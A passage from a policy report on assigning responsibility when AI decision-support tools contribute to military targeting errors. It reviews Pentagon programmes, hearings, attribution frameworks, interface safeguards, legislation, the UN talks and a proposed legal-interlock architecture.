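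Seven of the plan's 11 objectives were mostly complete in February 2025, but the Pentagon had fully met none of them by the deadline. The DoD Inspector General blamed slow hiring and weak oversight as well as the later cuts. The senior committee in charge did not assign the plan's actions to offices until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began. As of September 2025, it had not met again. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had lost many of its staff and leaders, although federal law still requires the Pentagon to operate it.

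The evaluation also raised a problem with language. The plan required the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, to standardise the terms that intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty. The inspector general doubted that the Joint Staff's work met the plan's intent, and the Joint Staff disagreed. Without common terms, an inquiry might find the word "confident" in a message and still not know how much certainty the sender meant to convey or how the operator understood it.

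The Pentagon's policy chief disagreed that the department needed a plan to ensure it complied with the law on civilian casualties. A spokesperson told Stars and Stripes (2026) that final decisions on the programme were pending and that the department remained committed to minimising civilian harm. Work on a standard data process and a repository had stalled when the platform ended, according to a later report cited by The Intercept in July (2026). By August, a partial restoration of the programme was possible, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

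A finished platform would have held incident reports, which people could have compared. If three units had each reported a strike on a man with raised hands, someone could have noticed that the same software was involved each time. Those reports could later have helped show what a commander or supplier knew about the fault. They would not have shown what an individual operator knew, because the platform was not meant to hold screen recordings.

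### The September 2026 hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, the House of Representatives body that heard Chapa and Brown, also heard the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. She said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She wanted tests under realistic time pressure to establish whether operators can interrupt a system and whether others can trace its decisions later.

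Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that the military currently has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful attacks on civilians. She proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. This would be a useful start, but a yes or no would reveal little, since the entry for Minab would be "yes" whether or not Maven had made a mistake. The reports would also have to specify what the software did and what people expected it to do.

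Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and called for reviews of whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets correctly. Such reviews would also help investigators judge individual operators. An operator may reasonably trust a label that has proved right 99 times in 100, but if nobody has measured the error rate, investigators cannot know whether the operator's trust was reasonable.

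The commission opened with a story from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. An American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic in his face and ordered his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. If Ellison had ordered his soldiers to fire, investigators might have had only his word for what he saw. When an operator works from a screen, investigators can have better evidence if someone saves what the screen showed.

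### Can a framework for cyberattacks help?

The Tripartite Attribution Framework, a proposal for tracing responsibility for cyberattacks carried out by AI, separates three questions that an inquiry might otherwise merge. It uses "attribution" loosely, for tracing responsibility to people as well as States. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, define its levels as follows:

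- *Technical.* Does the forensic evidence show which State's system carried out the operation?
- *Operational.* Does a record identify the unit or commander that configured and activated the system?
- *Command.* Did the commander who authorised it know, or should they have known, what kind of acts it would carry out, and did they fail to take reasonable measures to prevent unlawful use?

Technical evidence can link a state to a cyberattack without showing who authorised it. Strong technical evidence links the United States and Israel to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but no public record shows who authorised its use. An American indictment traced NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to 65 countries in 2017, to Russian military intelligence, but the chain of command that authorised its spread beyond Ukraine remains undocumented. For the Volt Typhoon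 intrusions into American infrastructure, even the technical evidence is weak, because the attackers chose methods that leave few distinctive traces.

Separating the technical, operational and command levels would help with the drone too. Identifying the State that fired a missile is often easier than tracing malware, so the technical level might take little time. At the operational level, investigators would look for whoever activated the classifier for the mission and set its threshold. At the command level, they would ask whether the commander knew that the software ignored surrender. But Malik and colleagues acknowledge that knowing what a system *could* do may not be enough to convict a commander, because appeals judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected liability based on knowledge of any risk, however low.

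A more basic limitation for decision support systems is that the framework deals with weapons that act without a human approving each engagement, so none of its levels covers what an operator saw or believed. Investigators could answer all three questions about the drone and still not know whether the operator noticed the raised hands. They would need to add a level for the operator, covering the four layers of knowledge.

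Malik and colleagues add a fourth level for democratic oversight. A government would have to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon, and the body could then question the people who had reviewed the decision in a closed session. They argue that a false written summary is easy to produce, whereas follow-up questions can expose someone who never examined the record. They know of no direct test of this idea. Such questioning would also suit an inquiry that interviews an operator, a commander and an engineer separately and compares their answers with the logs. Of the six national oversight bodies they examined, at most one could lawfully receive such a notification today, so nearly every country would have to change its law first.

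## What would keep the choice open and the responsibility clear?

Proposals for safer targeting systems often promise "human control", which is too vague a goal to judge them by. It is more useful to ask whether a measure would give the operator a real option. For the operator of Nardacci's drone, that would mean a chance to notice the surrender and spare the man. It is also useful to ask whether the measure specifies, before any strike, who must answer if that option is missing. A log of every approval, for example, helps investigators find the person who approved a strike, but it doesn't give that person any more information before deciding.

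Four design measures would address failures like those in the drone scenario and at Minab. The last column suggests who should be responsible for each, based on who has the power to provide it.

| Measure | Option it could restore | Who should answer if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A "possible surrender" flag that pauses the engagement | To spare or verify | The official who accepted the system |
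| The age and source of the data, shown beside each label | To verify | The official who approved the display |
| A second check that uses a separate source | To verify or refuse | The commander who set the procedure |
| Planted false targets | None directly, but they show whether reviewers use the options they have | The commander of the reviewing unit |

### A flag that pauses the engagement

Nardacci wants buyers to ask whether ambiguous signs of surrender would trigger a "pause for verification" pathway in the system. In the drone scenario, the software would mark the raised hands as a possible surrender, block the approval button and show the operator the video. The designers would also have to decide what happens if nobody responds. If the attack resumed after ten seconds, an overloaded operator would lose the choice again, so the default should normally be to hold fire.

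A pause can also fail because of how the controls work. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the US Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate extra step. According to an April 2026 policy paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a tactical director later ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. The order automatically triggered an engagement, and the missile hit an American Navy jet and killed its pilot. The director had either not known about the automatic step or forgotten it.

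Enemy troops might fake surrender to make the system pause. Nardacci replies that the law of war has always operated amid deception, and that its duties still apply when some signals are false. He recommends testing systems against fake signals before armed forces use them. The flag also only pauses the attack, so an operator who sees the man pick up his rifle can resume it. The pause could still endanger soldiers under fire at close range, but it is usually much less dangerous for a drone crew watching from a distance.

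Suppose that 10 of 1,000 engagements involve someone who is surrendering. The software flags 9 of the 10, but also about 50 of the other 990, or 5%. Operators see about 59 flags, and roughly 85% of them are false alarms. If each flag causes a 20-second pause, the pauses add up to about 20 minutes, or just over one second per engagement on average. The lost time is small, but operators might start to dismiss a warning that is usually wrong. Nardacci wants the people who set the threshold for flagging to record why they chose it, which would at least show who accepted the trade-off.

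### Dates, second checks and planted targets

Showing when someone last verified a label takes almost none of the operator's time, but reviewers may stop noticing the dates if most are old. A stricter system would block approval of any target whose record had passed a set age until someone rechecked it. An officer could waive the block only by signing for it. Palantir's changes after the Minab strike partly achieve this.

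A second check helps only if it is independent of the first. If two reviewers each notice 80% of wrong labels, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they notice 96%. The second reviewer may add almost nothing if both rely on the same database. In the flight simulator, two-person crews did no better than people working alone. The second reviewer should use another source, such as recent imagery or public business listings, and should not see the first reviewer's conclusion.

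There is some experimental evidence that design can reduce deference to AI. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of presenting AI advice to 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who were given it immediately with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, which matters because soldiers may work around a tool that annoys them. Choosing ingredients is very different from approving a strike, but the method would transfer easily to fixed targets. A reviewer could describe a building from recent images before seeing its military label. At Minab, that might have meant describing painted walls and a football pitch before reading that the site belonged to the IRGC.

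Airports already use software that inserts false targets, such as pictures of weapons, into X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert and measure how well they do. People are bad at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of targets that appeared in half the images, but 30% of those that appeared in 1% of images.

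A targeting unit could do something similar with invented records of schools and clinics that carry old military labels. If reviewers approved 15 of 20 as targets, their commander would know that the review was not working and could not credibly claim otherwise after a real mistake. A planted target might reach a strike list, so these records would need invented coordinates and a lock that kept them away from weapons. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the fakes without getting better at checking real targets.

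### Who signs for a missing safeguard?

Nardacci's checklist for officials who buy and certify these systems has five parts:

- *Feasibility.* Has someone independent of the developer reviewed whether the system could recognise surrender where it will operate?
- *Reasons for leaving it out.* Have officials recorded why, whether the decision is permanent, and what legal risk it creates?
- *Escalation.* Can a person step in before an irreversible act, within the time the system really allows?
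- *Audit.* Have independent testers tried real and faked surrenders, and kept the results?
- *Command.* Has the command that authorised the system reviewed and acknowledged the risk?

He also suggests ways to judge feasibility, such as whether a prototype has worked in a realistic environment and responds fast enough. These criteria make it harder to dismiss a safeguard as impossible without testing it.

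The checklist does better on the second test than the first. A buyer could complete every document, explain convincingly why the drone has no surrender category, and still deploy it without one. The checklist also covers only surrender, though officials could ask the same questions about data age or a dropped civilian-harm review. It calls for acknowledgement by the authorising command, which could be an office of several people, so requiring one name for each omission would be clearer. For the drone, the entry might read: "No surrender category. The prototype gave too many false alarms. Do not use against people in cities." The entry would also name an officer with the authority to change or ground the system and give a date for review. When that officer moved to another post, a successor would have to sign.

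A September 2026 Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons shows that the department can assign clear responsibility for decisions. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo gives every approval hurdle a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for escalation, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. But the memo aims to remove barriers to using weapons, and ExecutiveGov's account mentions no similar signature requirement for someone who removes a safeguard. Australia comes closer to keeping responsibility clear. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that Australian defence policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI-enabled function and a record of every delegation.

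Officers may resist signing because a prosecutor could use the signature as evidence of what they knew. Some might avoid that risk by restoring the safeguard, which would be a good result, but others might refuse to approve useful systems. Armed forces could reduce that problem by treating a reasoned decision to accept a risk more leniently than an undocumented one.

The same idea could apply to individual strikes. Investigators will later need a record of the approval, and an operator who overrides a warning should also have to record a reason. Requiring a reason for every approval would probably lead operators to enter the same sentence hundreds of times.

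ARI would put some of this information in a "model card", a document that a supplier would have to deliver before getting a contract. The card would list gaps in the training data, known failures and uses to avoid. ARI gives the example of Maven's image recognition, which developers initially trained on Middle Eastern imagery. It was little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until they added images from there. A commander would learn about such a gap from the card, but the card would not record who had decided to accept it.

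### What can five seconds achieve?

ARI also wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as they notified Congress. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. ARI accepts that a minimum time does not guarantee meaningful oversight, but the rule would make human approval the default, so armed forces would have to justify removing it.

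The evidence for five seconds is thin. ARI writes that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after seven. It cites a 2017 laboratory study of automated driving by Zhenji Lu and colleagues, in which 34 people watched short traffic animations and then placed the cars on a plan. Their accuracy in placing the cars levelled off at around 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of the cars' speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. An operator deciding whether a man is surrendering has to judge what he is doing as well as where he is. ARI also weakens its own case for five seconds by arguing that operators with ten seconds or less cannot process a recommendation and override it.

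Five seconds might be enough for someone already watching clear video to notice raised hands and stop an attack, but not to open a file or ask for a newer image. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each Lavender name, four times ARI's minimum, and he still could not examine the intelligence. ARI's rule covers only autonomous engagements, so it would not have applied to him or to the operator of Nardacci's drone. Units might also treat a legal minimum as the normal time for a decision.

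Testing each system would give a better figure. A unit could plant errors, vary the time limit and measure how long trained reviewers need to catch nine out of ten. If they need 40 seconds with a particular screen, a commander who allows 15 would have to explain the difference.

### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) summarises it as requiring designs that leave room for human judgement, weapons that perform reliably under realistic conditions, and users who follow the law of war. The directive also calls for an interface that trained operators can readily understand, but an operator could understand the label on the drone's screen and still not know about the raised hands.

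The directive covers semi-autonomous weapon systems as well as autonomous ones. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one whose software points out potential targets to an operator, so it would probably cover Nardacci's drone if the drone also carried the missile. It is much less clear whether the directive covers software such as Maven, which supplies targets to many weapons but is not part of any one of them. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon and that the definitions need updating.

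A new version of the directive is overdue. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update it. By November, Blycha and colleagues had found no public evidence of an update. The memorandum also calls for contract terms or other means to stop suppliers from materially modifying AI systems without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help with the second test, because an official should have approved any update that removed a warning.

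Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what would protect them if the update cut testing or limited human judgement. But Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change".

Other Pentagon policies put more emphasis on speed. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that the 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning military workflows around what AI can do. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. A workflow redesign is a good time to apply the second test, because the Pentagon could require whoever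 does the redesign to sign for each check it removes.

The military also revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

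Existing guidelines do not always reach the people who build these systems. In October 2026 Congress's auditors published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. An unmonitored system can keep hiding the same fact from one operator after another. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the division responsible for teaching these principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

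Congress has considered a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). It passes the second test only if the law identifies which human is responsible, since otherwise the operator is the easiest person to name. The House version of the defence bill, passed in July, would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The Senate had not begun debating its own version by then, and in October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust limits (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

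### The UN talks and the call for a halt

The UN talks concern weapons that attack without human approval, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), so any agreement would probably not cover Lavender, Maven or Nardacci's drone. Even that limited agreement is uncertain. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block them. At the November review conference, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts can still recommend a binding protocol when they finish their two years of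 work, Anews reports.

*AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the campaign group Article 36, calls on States to stop using AI as a basis for recommending targets until international rules are in place. The group wants those rules to prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, let people keep their personal data out of these systems, and make States disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results. It argues that imagined benefits for civilians should not outweigh the harm seen in real wars.

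A halt would prevent software from hiding a surrender, but it would also remove software that might reveal one. It would not have corrected the old label at Minab, which a better AI check might have caught. No treaty on decision support is under negotiation, so a halt "until rules exist" could last indefinitely. The group's demand for disclosure is easier to defend, since outsiders cannot judge the claimed benefits or harms without it. Its proposed ban on AI as the "primary" basis for a decision would be hard to enforce. The Israeli military already says its systems are never the sole basis for identifying a target, and an army could make the same claim when a person spends only 20 seconds approving one.

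Opponents of new rules argue that existing law is sufficient. The United States and Russia have both argued in the UN talks that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, and the argument is stronger for decision-support systems because people still decide whether to attack. Article 57 requires armies to do everything feasible to verify targets, whatever tools they use. New rules could also quickly become outdated or discourage the use of tools that protect civilians.

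Existing law largely covers the attacker's duties but is less adequate on how armies will carry them out. It requires an attacker to spare a man who should be recognised as surrendering, but it does not require a screen to show his hands or an official to sign off on a screen that doesn't. States could add these requirements without a treaty. A defence ministry could put them in its next contract, and a commander could order a second check immediately.

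### Legal limits that a machine can check

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues proposed in a paper published in November 2026, would put some of the rules into the software. An independent registry would link every AI system to a legal person, which for a military system would be the defence ministry. Staff would write the rules of engagement and the mission plan both in ordinary language and as conditions that a computer could check. Before the system acted, a component called the legal interlock would compare the proposed act with those conditions, then allow it, deny it or refer it to a named person.

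For some attacks, the rules could require separate clearance from a commander and a legal officer. A chip in an aircraft could enforce limits on area, time and type of target even if the radio link failed. The system would also record who set each limit, and checking the software's registered state could show whether someone had retrained it after its legal review. Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains and leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They have not yet published results from their simulations.

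AULA does well on the second test because it records a responsible officer before the mission begins. Whether it restores an option depends on what information reaches the interlock. A rule against attacking anyone who is surrendering would not have saved the man in Nardacci's scenario, because the software never reported a surrender to the interlock. At Minab, AULA could have rejected data from an unverified source, but the school's military label came from the official database, and confirming where a record came from does not establish that it is still true.

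Blycha and colleagues acknowledge several of the limits. Commanders and legal officers would still have to judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Nobody has worked out how to present referred decisions clearly at the speed and volume the system would generate. If someone approved an attack without thinking, AULA would record the approval under that person's name but not prevent it. If the screen showed only a label, the drone operator would be permanently recorded as having made a choice they never really had.
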